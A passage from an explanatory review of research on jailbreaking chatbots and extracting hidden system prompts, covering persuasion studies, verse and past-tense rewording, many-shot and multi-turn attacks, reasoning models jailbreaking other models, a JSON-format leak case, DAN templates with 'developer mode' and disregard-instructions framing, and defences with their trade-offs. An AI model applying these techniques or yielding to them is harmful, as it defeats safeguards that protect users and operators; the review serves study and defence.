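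They also tested the real safeguards of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking until the model refused them, and wrote parallel versions about unicorns and magic potions as a control. PAIR and a similar method got the model to answer more than 99% of the problems about bombs and drugs, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the control versions.

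Souly and colleagues had also found, in two tests of 37 jailbreak methods, that the methods best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. In one test, they applied the methods to forbidden requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered anyway. In the other, they applied them to ordinary exam questions and sent those to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. A model seems to answer less well when it also has to decode a message or play a role.

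This is a reason to distrust high success rates, but not to dismiss jailbreaks altogether. On GPT-4o, about two-thirds of the 37 methods scored below 0.2 out of 1, but an attacker who could pick the best method for each request would have scored 0.95. Huang and colleagues also doubt that school subjects are a good stand-in for malicious requests. That doubt is reasonable, because a mistake that would ruin the answer to a sum may not stop a fraudulent email from fooling somebody.

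### Persuasion

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tactics people use to get round rules, such as flattery or claiming to know the boss, also work on GPT-4o mini. The team, mainly from the Wharton School, included the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose seven principles of persuasion the study used. The two test requests, both of which the model often refuses, were to call the user a jerk and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic.

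For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive message and a control that matched it in length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for example, the persuasive message said that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help, and the control said the same of someone who knew nothing about AI. They ran each of the 28 combinations of request, principle and version 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. A language model judged whether GPT-4o mini had complied, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the controls and 72.0% with the persuasive messages.

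In a follow-up published in May 2026, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Across 126,000 conversations about six regulated drugs and chemicals, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Penn Today covered the study in July in *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*.

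The table gives compliance in per cent, first with the control and then with persuasion.

| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: an expert is involved | 31.9 → 72.4 | 4.7 → 95.2 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment: a smaller request comes first | 18.8 → 100 | 0.7 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking: praise | 28.3 → 49.6 | 99.9 → 99.6 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity: a favour comes first | 12.2 → 22.5 | 85.4 → 92.3 | 24 → 31 |
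| Scarcity: time is short | 13.2 → 85.1 | 47.9 → 77.0 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof: others do it | 90.4 → 95.8 | 1.0 → 17.5 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity: a shared bond | 2.1 → 46.5 | 29.6 → 54.2 | 23 → 45 |
| All | 28.1 → 67.4 | 38.5 → 76.5 | 35.3 → 51.3 |

The comparison within each pair is sound because the two messages differ very little and the numbers are large enough to rule out chance. In the follow-up, persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of these increases were statistically significant. In some individual cases, compliance changed much more than the average. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played a chemistry student, and a woman asked the student about a steroid. The model answered 6% of the time when the woman was a stranger and 66% when she was the student's sister, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which ran a longer version of the July article.

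In 2025, GPT-4o mini explained how to make lidocaine in 0.7% of conversations with one control message and 99.9% with another, though neither message was meant to persuade. Incidental details of wording could therefore change compliance from almost never to almost always. For this reason, the persuasion principles can't be ranked against each other, as the researchers warn.

The follow-up has a similar puzzle. The persuasive messages for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all got answers less often than the controls for commitment, which got them 47% of the time. In the example the researchers give, the commitment control is just the bare question. If that example is typical, simply asking would have worked better than invoking a famous scientist. Most of the messages for these four principles also cast the model as a chemistry student, which may have made it more likely to refuse.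 Persuasion would then have offset only part of the role play's effect.

The 35% and 51% figures also don't show how often these models help with drug synthesis in general. The researchers first tried many substances and kept those that the models neither always refused nor always explained how to make, because an effect of persuasion is hard to detect at either extreme. A pilot with GPT-4o had this problem, since compliance was already close to zero or 100% in about half of the cases.

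The increase fell from about 39 points in the first study to 16 in the second. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' reasoning and to the easier request in the 2025 study, the insult. The insult can't explain much of the drop, because compliance with the lidocaine request alone rose by 38 points in that study. The team also rewrote the messages between studies, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the models alone. Still, the models' written reasoning shows some resistance, and sometimes identifies the flattery as flattery.

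The researchers call the models "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social pressure much as people do. They attribute this to training. In the text that models learn from, people defer to experts and return favours, and human raters reward replies that seem polite and cooperative. In their account, a persuasive message therefore makes a cooperative reply more likely, even if the model feels no pressure. This fits the idea of competing objectives, but the experiments measure only behaviour and can't confirm the cause.

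### Verse, stories and the past tense

Persuasion adds a reason to comply, but other experiments change only the form of the request. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 short poems in English and Italian. Each poem made a forbidden request through imagery and ended with an instruction. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies and judged 62% of the replies unsafe. They gave no rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much the verse contributed.

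Their second experiment had a baseline. They took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn each one into verse. The share of unsafe replies rose from 8.08% for the prose to 43.07% for the verse. The average hides very large differences between companies:

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
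| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

The verse worked less often than the prose on Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.6% against 2.3%). Using verse worked for all 12 kinds of harmful request, but not on every company's models.

Three language models voted on whether each reply was unsafe, using a broad definition that included "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" even if the reply contained nothing useful. One of the three judges, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the verses and was among the 25 models under attack. Human raters largely agreed with the votes on a sample of 600 replies, but they followed the same instructions. The rise from 8% to 43% is therefore good evidence that verse reduces refusals, but much weaker evidence that it produces dangerous answers.

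Within a family, the larger models often did worse. GPT-5 nano gave unsafe answers to none of the 20 handwritten poems, GPT-5 mini to one and GPT-5 to two. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to two, and the larger Claude Opus 4.1 to seven. These numbers are small, but the pattern resembles the earlier result with Base64. The smaller models may have done better because they didn't understand the metaphors.

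Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tested which features of a poem help a jailbreak succeed. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model on which jailbreaks succeeded 10.44% of the time in prose and 46.92% in verse. In 30 pairs of poems and prose requests, they removed each poetic feature in turn from the poems and added it to the prose. Removing the rhymes made 5 of the 30 successful poems fail, and adding rhymes to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers.

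In those seven cases, though, the rhyme itself was not the cause. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced alarming words with milder ones. The outcomes changed when they put the alarming words back into the poems and took them out of the prose, but swapping neutral words made no such difference. Much of poetry's effect may therefore come from vocabulary, although the researchers prefer to say that many small oddities add up. The poems also averaged more than three times the length of the prose, which may have helped.

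The same study looked at the model's attention, meaning how much it draws on each earlier word as it writes. A simple classifier could use these patterns to tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting which poems would succeed. So the model does process poems differently from prose, but its training to refuse seems not to be linked to the unusual style, which fits mismatched generalization. However, this result comes from one fairly small model with weaker refusals than GPT-5 or Claude.

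Role play works similarly, by putting the request inside a fiction. Claude v1.3 already refused simple role play in 2023. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) tried a less obvious kind of fiction, hiding forbidden requests in 40 short science-fiction stories and asking 26 models for a literary analysis of the plot. They reported an overall success rate of 71.3%, with rates for individual models ranging from about a third for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max.

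Claude Haiku 4.5 had resisted nearly all the poems, so resisting one disguise may not protect a model against another. Unlike with the poems, model size made no clear difference. When models refused, they seldom pointed out the hidden request, and the researchers suspect that general caution protected them more than recognizing the trick did.

One caption in the paper gives 71.3% as the figure for the ten best-performing prompts, in which case the average for all 40 stories would be lower. The paper also predicts that the stories will beat both direct requests and ordinary fiction, but it reports no rates for either. The literary task may matter as much as the fiction, since vendors train models to do helpful work such as analysing a text. The stories probably work through both of the causes that Wei and colleagues proposed.

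An even smaller change is to put the request in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on GPT-4o with 100 harmful requests in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2025). The model complied with 1% of the requests when asked directly and 88% when asked in the past tense. For the past-tense figure, the researchers allowed 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if any of them worked. By the earlier calculation, a one-in-ten chance of success for each rewording would be enough to give 88%.

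The measured success rate again depends on the judge. When Huang and colleagues tested the past-tense study's judging instructions, people agreed with only 40% of the successes the judge reported, although this test used GPT-4o mini as the judge and a different set of replies. The 88% is therefore best read as an upper estimate for a persistent attacker using a 2024 model, but the increase from 1% is still large. Safety training seems to have covered requests for instructions much better than questions about history, which is another case of mismatched generalization.

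### Long conversations and long prompts

All these framing experiments used a single message, but an attacker can also spread a request over several. The best-known method is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024. The attacker starts with harmless questions about a subject and moves towards the forbidden part in small steps. The model's own answers become part of the context for the next message.

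In Wolf and colleagues' mixture theory, a model's polite replies count as evidence for good behaviour, so a jailbreak has to be longer. Gradual escalation may reverse this effect, because each time the model complies with a slightly worse request, its reply makes further compliance more likely.

The Wharton team tested commitment with a controlled, two-step version of the same idea. They first asked for something similar but milder, then for the real target. In 2025 this raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for lidocaine. In 2026 it raised compliance among three newer models from 47% to 83%, the largest increase for any principle. Commitment was also the most reliable principle when Meincke and colleagues tried other insults and drugs.

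They attribute this to the human wish to be consistent. A plainer explanation is that the first exchange shows the model a similar question followed by a full answer, and language models are very good at continuing a pattern.

Many-shot jailbreaking takes this to an extreme. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, and puts the real question at the end. The method became possible when vendors enlarged the amount of text a model could read at once. Anil and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), found that its effect follows a power law. If p is the probability of the harmful reply and n the number of example dialogues, then approximately

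−log p = C × n^(−a)

where C and a are constants for a given model and task. The left side measures how unlikely the reply is, and every doubling of n shrinks it by the same proportion.

If a is 0.5, for example, four times as many examples halve the left side. If the harmful reply has a probability of one in 1,000 with 16 examples, that probability rises to about one in 32 with 64 examples and about one in 6 with 256. A handful of examples does almost nothing, so the model would appear safe in a test that stops at five or ten. Each further gain also takes far more text than the last. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, every added sentence multiplies the odds by the same factor.

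Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when models learned harmless tasks from examples. This makes the attack hard to train away, because learning from examples in the prompt is one of a language model's most useful abilities. The usual kinds of safety training raised C but hardly changed a, which moved the line up on a graph with logarithmic scales while barely changing its slope. An attacker with room for more examples could therefore still succeed.

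Nikolić and colleagues later tested many-shot jailbreaking on Llama 3.1 models, using prompts with 50, 100 and 200 examples. Against the 70-billion-weight model instructed to refuse biology questions, the method worked less than 20% of the time, which put it near the bottom by success rate. Its main advantage was that when it did work, the answers were nearly as accurate as usual, unlike PAIR's. The examples leave the real question unchanged, so the model has nothing to decode.

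These studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Huang and colleagues re-tested 11 methods, including some that take several turns, on 12 Llama and GPT models and scored all the results with the same strict judge. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models in the same family. Some methods did far worse than their inventors had reported, often because repeated rewriting had changed the question, so the model answered a different question from the original.

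### Models that persuade other models

Until recently, a person had to write these persuasive messages. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave the task to four reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. In each conversation, one of these models received one of 70 harmful goals and general advice on persuasion, then talked to a target model for ten turns without further help. With nine targets, this produced 25,200 messages. Three language models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, rated every reply for harm from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 were also targets.

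The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced at least one reply with the top score. The rates for individual attackers and targets were all lower. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one of the nine targets on 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a top-scoring reply on 90% of the goals, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on only 2.86% (two of the 70). Even in cybercrime, the category with the most successes, only 7.89% of the targets' individual replies got the top score.

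The researchers ran two controls. In the first, they put the 70 requests directly to the targets. Even DeepSeek-V3, the weakest target, gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of them, so the conversation clearly made a difference. In the second, they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker for ten of the goals. Only 4 of the 900 replies it obtained got the top score, and the researchers concluded that reasoning was essential.

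That conclusion goes a little too far. DeepSeek-V3, the attacker without reasoning, had an average harm score of 0.885, higher than the 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, which does reason. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or lost track of its role and began to defend against a jailbreak. The other three reasoning models were much better persuaders than DeepSeek-V3, but reasoning alone was evidently not enough. "Autonomous" is also somewhat overstated. When the researchers gave an attacker only a brief order to jailbreak, without advice on how to handle refusals or which strategies to try, it didn't appear able to succeed.

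The attackers used tactics familiar from the experiments with people's messages. They used flattery or friendly rapport in 85% of their messages, an educational or research setting in 69%, a hypothetical situation in 66% and technical jargon to bury the request in 44%. Most of these tactics came from suggestions the attackers had received, and they invented little themselves. They also differed in persistence. Gemini 2.5 Flash would often thank the target after one success and stop asking, while Grok 3 Mini pressed for more detail.

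Hagendorff and colleagues checked 100 of the judges' ratings by hand and closely agreed with them, but they couldn't verify that the harmful instructions were accurate, so the jailbreak tax may apply here too. Even so, the study shows that the attack now takes less human effort. Anyone with one good set of instructions can start thousands of conversations, without a skilled person spending an afternoon on each.

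The researchers also tried a simple defence against DeepSeek-R1, again on ten of the goals. To every message the target received, they added a fixed instruction to refuse firmly if anything earlier in the conversation had asked for or built up to something harmful. Only 5 of 900 messages then led to a top-scoring reply, and the average harm score fell from 1.84 to 0.86. They didn't measure how many harmless conversations this instruction would have cut short.

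## Experiments on extracting hidden system prompts

A model can reveal its system prompt by copying text that is already in its context, above the user's question. This takes no specialist knowledge, whereas explaining how to make a drug requires knowing the chemistry, and somebody has to judge whether the explanation would work. Models routinely repeat, summarise and translate text, and most people who ask them to do so have innocent reasons. For example, a customer may ask Acme's assistant to repeat the list of kettles it gave a minute ago. Training a model to refuse questions about drugs does little to teach it to treat Acme's system prompt differently from that list.

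Results for harmful answers therefore provide little evidence about extraction. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) warns that success at jailbreaking or injection doesn't establish success at extraction, although the same techniques can help with all three. Defences against prompt injection don't reliably stop extraction either. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a detector built for prompt injection caught only 38.3% of a collection of extraction attempts, because many of the attempts don't tell the model to abandon its task.

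### The first measurements

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) tested 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications on GPT-3, which received the developer's instructions and the user's text as a single passage. The researchers tried to make the model print a phrase of their choice, which they called goal hijacking, or print its own instructions, which they called prompt leaking. Their most effective wording made 58.6% of the applications print a hostile phrase.

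Leaking was harder and depended heavily on the wording. A plain order to print the instructions worked for one application in 35 (2.9%). Presenting the task as proofreading raised the rate to 12.1%, and changing one word of that version raised it to 23.6%.

These rates are for single wordings, but a real attacker can try many. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) wrote five questions by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into another 100. They tested 11 models, using 853 prompts from three collections as the hidden text. For each prompt, a program compared the replies and picked the one most likely to be genuine. Recovering a prompt from GPT-4 this way cost less than a dollar.

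Zhang and colleagues knew the hidden prompts, so they could mark the guesses. For an exact match, every sentence of the prompt had to appear in the guess, and a single changed capital letter meant failure. The looser test used the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in both the prompt p and the guess g, even with other words in between. If LCS(p, g) is the length of that sequence and |p| the length of the prompt, the guess passed when

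LCS(p, g)/|p| ≥ 0.9

The attacks extracted 63.3% of GPT-4's prompts exactly and 86.0% by the looser test. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 46.7% and 87.5%. Every model averaged at least 67.9% on the looser test. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama 2 chat models all received the hidden prompt under a separate label, which evidently didn't protect it. However, none of these prompts included an instruction to keep them secret.

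A recovered prompt can also help identify the model behind a service. The attacker gives the prompt to several candidate models and checks which answers most like the service. With six candidates, this method picked the right model for 71.7% of 60 simulated services.

### Agents that choose their own questions

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent do the questioning. They began with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which delegates some work to subagents that have their own system prompts. When the researchers asked Claude Code to compare its prompt with those of its subagents, it immediately disclosed its own. The subagents refused at first, but Claude Code persuaded them to disclose theirs after the researchers told it to use an extraction strategy. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

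The researchers then built a system that could do this to other models. They supplied 14 strategies for single messages and 14 for longer conversations, including several of the persuasion principles that the Wharton team tested. The agent writes the actual questions and learns which strategies work on each target. Before each attempt it picks the strategy with the highest value of

r + √2 × √(ln N/n)

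where r is the strategy's success rate so far, n the number of times the agent has tried it, and N the total number of attempts. The second term is large for strategies the agent has seldom tried. Suppose that after ten attempts one strategy has worked twice in five tries and another has failed in its only try. The first scores 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36 and the second 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent gives the second another chance.

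In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran the agent against 41 models, with up to 20 attempts on each, and reported success on all of them. A single message was enough in 86% of successful extractions. Extraction took an average of 4.8 conversation turns for models available only through their vendors, and 1.3 for open models that hobbyists and small companies had retrained.

The learning seems to matter less than these results suggest. In a test with a known prompt and three attempts per model, the agent's best guess for DeepSeek V3 scored 0.752 for similarity to the true text, where 1 is a perfect match. An older, fixed collection of handwritten questions scored 0.950. The agent did better on GPT-4o, the hardest target, but only by 0.727 to 0.701. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that made a plain request scored 0.801 with three attempts, ahead of the full system's 0.756. The full system overtook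 it with five attempts (0.867) and improved slightly with ten (0.889).

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A language model asked for its system prompt can invent a plausible one instead of copying the real one. Researchers who set the prompt themselves can check the model's answer against it. Xia, Sun and colleagues list the usual measures in *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (2025), including exact matches, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and similarity of meaning. They point out that these checks require the true prompt, which outsiders don't have for most commercial products.

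A similarity score can mislead even when the true prompt is known. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares an instruction telling an agent to read the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them with two altered versions. One told the agent to refuse all three tasks, and the other gave the right orders in different words and a different layout. On a common measure of word overlap, the version with the opposite meaning scored 84 out of 100 and the correct one 27. The wrong version also scored higher on BertScore, which is meant to capture meaning, by 96.7 to 86.5.

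A researcher can avoid this problem by hiding a random code in the prompt and checking whether the model reveals it. A model that hasn't read an eight-digit code has one chance in 100 million of guessing it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) used hidden secrets in this way, as some public contests have. If the code appears in the output, the model has almost certainly disclosed something real, though the text around it may still be invented.

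Testers who don't know a chatbot's prompt usually check whether different questions on different occasions produce the same instructions. If they do, the instructions are more likely to be real. Suppose a tester asks Acme's assistant for its rules and is told that it may never offer more than 15% off. The tester thinks it equally likely that the model copied this rule from its prompt or made it up. Asked again the next day, the assistant gives the same figure. A model that copies might repeat the figure nine times in ten, while one that picks at random from ten plausible discounts would repeat it one time in ten. The match is therefore nine times as likely if the rule is real, which raises the tester's confidence from 50% to 90%, and another match raises it to nearly 99%.

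But a model that makes up a figure is more likely to choose a common one. If 15% is the usual limit in the shop policies it learned from, it may invent that figure nine times in ten as well. A match is then equally likely whether the assistant is copying a hidden prompt or inventing one, so the tester's confidence should stay at 50% however often the assistant repeats the figure. General rules have the same problem, since nearly any chatbot will describe itself as helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with crime, whether or not a hidden prompt tells it to be.

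In *Just Ask*, Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the replies had an average similarity of at least 0.7, both when the agent repeated a strategy and when it switched to another. They reported success with 41 models, but a threshold of 0.8 reduces that number to 30, and 0.85 reduces it to 19. They also graded what they had recovered. Only Grok, or 2% of the sample, supplied actual prompt text. Another 29% gave detailed descriptions of specific rules, and 68% gave little more than the model's name and generic guidelines. These grades are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "full or near-complete system prompt recovery".

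Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt. The researchers accessed them through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many vendors' models. Developers who use such services normally write the system prompt themselves. A model without a system prompt can still answer questions about its principles from what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied that there was a document to quote.

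Eleven of the 41 models also gave the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never gave the right one. StepFun's model Step3 gave DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer under four of the five strategies listed for it. Its replies still had an average similarity of 0.77, so the extraction counted as a success.

Agreement between replies is more useful when researchers have calibrated it on known prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extraction attempts to estimate how much of the true prompt a reply contained by comparing it with the other replies. Its high-confidence estimates were right more than 90% of the time on four of the five models the researchers highlight, and at least 80% of the time on the fifth. But every service in that test had a hidden prompt, so these figures can't show how often the method would mistake a model's general description of itself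 for a hidden prompt.

Comparing an extracted prompt with text obtained another way gives stronger evidence. Claude Code is installed on the user's computer, and other people had already recovered prompts from it by reverse-engineering the software. Zheng and colleagues compared one of these, for a subagent that searches files, with the version their agent had obtained by asking. The similarity score was 0.94, which is less conclusive than it looks because two generic self-descriptions score 0.89 in the paper's own illustration. It is more persuasive that both versions contain the same specific ban on creating, changing or deleting files.

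The method did less well on other systems. It scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI published for Grok and 0.87 against the public source code of Google's Gemini CLI, a programming assistant, but only 0.67 against OpenAI's Codex CLI, whose code is also public.

A published prompt may also be out of date. Zhang and colleagues extracted a prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet on 13 March 2024 and compared it with a published version dated 4 March. The two were very similar, but the extracted text lacked three sentences and had one extra. Extractions in several languages all had the same differences, so Anthropic may well have edited the prompt between those dates.

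Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test on 1,200 live applications across six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. Where possible, they asked developers to confirm suspected leaks. Otherwise they repeated the same question ten times, required consistent content in at least seven replies, and had two researchers review the records independently. By this standard, 1,064 applications leaked their prompts, and the rates on individual platforms ranged from 81.0% to 93.5%. The evidence for the unconfirmed leaks is still agreement between replies. But every leaked prompt contained the application's particular tasks and operating rules, which a model is less likely to invent consistently than general principles.

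### When the assistant changed its output format

An assistant can keep its system prompt secret and still disclose other parts of its context. In November 2026 the security company Quarkslab described a test of a customer-support assistant that a client was preparing to launch. Ayoub El Yadini's account, *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (2026), reports more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant, in a dozen different ways, to reveal something about itself, and all failed.

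The testers then stopped asking about the assistant and asked for its answers in JSON, a plain-text format that programs use to exchange data, with a label for each item. The first request failed too, but the next one produced a leak. Over the following attempts, the assistant disclosed which internal agents handled requests, what it had sent to its tools, documents written for support staff, and the output of its safety classifier. It never revealed the system prompt.

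To protect the client, El Yadini demonstrates the leaks on a replica with an invented health insurer and the model GPT-4.1 mini. The replica illustrates how the technique works but can't be used to estimate how often it would succeed, and Quarkslab didn't know which model the client used. The assistant first answers a question about an insurance claim normally, in prose. When the user repeats the question but asks for raw JSON, the assistant returns the tool's entire record.

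The safeguard was an instruction in the system prompt to refuse questions about the assistant, so it didn't cover a question about an insurance claim. The replica's software then passed the model's answer to the user without checking it. El Yadini concludes that the software has to check the answer as well, because an internal record looks the same in a reply regardless of the question.

Li and colleagues tested a related precaution, in which a model divided its output into reasoning, tool calls and a final answer, and a script passed on only the final answer. This made an existing extraction method less successful. The method also did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000 and began to include tools, procedures and defences.

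### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to tell the model to keep its prompt secret. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models, using known prompts in three versions: one with no such instruction, one with a sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and one with about 2,500 characters describing the extraction strategies and how to respond. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the true prompt.

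| Model | No instruction | One sentence | Long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The single sentence lowered the average by 6.0% and the long instruction by 18.4%. The remaining similarity probably overstates what leaked, because the hidden prompts were largely common principles such as honesty and refusing to assist with violence. The long instruction also had an advantage over any real one, since it listed the strategies the agent would use. The experiment measured only similarity, so we don't know how many innocent questions the long instruction would have made the models refuse.

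Among the live applications that leaked, about 52% had instructions against disclosure. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such instructions offer little protection. To know how much they help, we would also need to know what share of the 136 applications that didn't leak had them. If it was also about half, the instructions made no difference, but if it was nearly all, they helped.

To find out why the defensive instructions fail, Yang and colleagues measured attention in three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In successful extractions, the models paid less attention to the defensive instruction and more to the attacker's question, starting with the first token of the reply. The question's raw scores were only slightly higher, but the exponential step that converts scores into shares of attention greatly enlarged the difference. This could explain the failures, though a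 model about to comply might pay less attention to the defensive instruction for some other reason.

Zhang and colleagues tested an output filter, which doesn't rely on the model to protect its prompt. The filter blanked any reply that shared five consecutive words with the hidden prompt, and it cut the success rate of their original questions to zero on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one other model. They then asked models to disguise the prompt while copying it, so that the filter would find no match but the attacker could restore the original. Alpaca-7B, a weak model, couldn't follow these instructions and leaked almost nothing. Vicuna-33B leaked 35.2% of its prompts on average, and Llama 2 70B leaked between 68.0% and 79.8%, depending on the collection of prompts.

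Bing Chat's filter apparently had the same weakness. The researchers' English request for its prompt failed, but asking for the prompt in Japanese worked, and they translated the result back. El Yadini's advice to filter answers is therefore sound but incomplete. Software can recognise a tool's record by its labels more easily than it can recognise every paraphrase of a paragraph, but a user might also ask for the record in a disguised form.

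Developers can also add a decoy prompt for attackers to find, or replace the prompt's text with numbers that steer the model but that nobody can read. Yang and colleagues compared seven defences, using 50 realistic system prompts, 200 extraction attempts per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model scored leakage and the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. Each cell in this table gives leakage (lower is better), then quality (higher is better).

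| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy prompt | 5.5, 7.1 | 6.2, 7.2 | 5.3, 6.3 |
| PromptKeeper, an output filter | 2.6, 4.0 | 5.9, 5.6 | 2.5, 4.5 |
| PromptObfuscation, a prompt rewritten as numbers | 1.1, 4.3 | 1.1, 5.3 | not tested |
| SysVec, a similar method | 1.1, 4.0 | 1.1, 4.4 | 2.0, 4.1 |

The three other defences, which also added text to the prompt, performed much like the decoy. The numerical prompts nearly eliminated leaks but made ordinary answers much worse, because developers have to train them on examples of the application's behaviour, and the examples don't cover everything the original prompt did. PromptKeeper also lowered quality, since it often misclassified ordinary replies as leaks. On Llama 3.1 it let through about as much as the decoy.

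Another approach is to detect the attempt before the model answers. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes a detector that uses signals from the model's own behaviour. It scored 0.990 on GLM-5.2 at separating attacks from ordinary requests, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.972 in the strictest test, which used material the detector had not seen before. A simpler version scored 0.886 in that test and wrongly flagged 27% of ordinary requests, which would make it useless for a shop.

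Yang and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of quality by leaving the prompt's text unchanged. Their method, AREA, adds a short string of trained numbers after the instruction against disclosure to keep the model's attention on it. They report about as little leakage as with PromptObfuscation and SysVec, and answers that scored over 33% better on average. But training the numbers requires access to the model's weights, so a shop that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the vendor.

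## What people use in practice: shared prompts, contests and interviews

People who jailbreak chatbots seldom need more software than a web browser. A chatbot takes instructions and replies in ordinary language, so anyone can tell whether a prompt worked, change a few words and try again. Many people start with a prompt copied from somebody else who got it to work.

### DAN and the spread of templates

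For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' own tags.

These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 79% of them had posted only one, which suggests that most of their owners were amateurs. Only 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days. The busiest account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and its owner quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

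Many of the jailbreaks were revisions of others. The researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn each prompt into every other, linked the pairs that were more than half alike, and ran a clustering algorithm, which found 131 groups. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. These small groups lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the 11 larger groups, which typically spread to seven sources.

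The earliest and most widespread group of prompts was DAN, short for "do anything now". The most typical version has ChatGPT play DAN, a character free of OpenAI's rules, who starts with a stock of points and loses some for each question it refuses.

The first copy in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. As OpenAI blocked old versions, users wrote new ones. In one later group of prompts, users claimed that ChatGPT was in a special developer mode and told it to disregard earlier instructions and make up an answer if it didn't know one. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the original DAN group. Across the collection, jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models. The original DAN group stopped spreading after October.

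Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, took a successful role-play template and altered one part at a time. Its success rate fell by almost half when they removed either the description of the character as immoral or the order never to refuse. Changing the characters' names made much less difference. This helps explain why such templates are easy to revise, since a user could rename DAN and rewrite the story around it while keeping the parts that mattered.

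### How long a template keeps working

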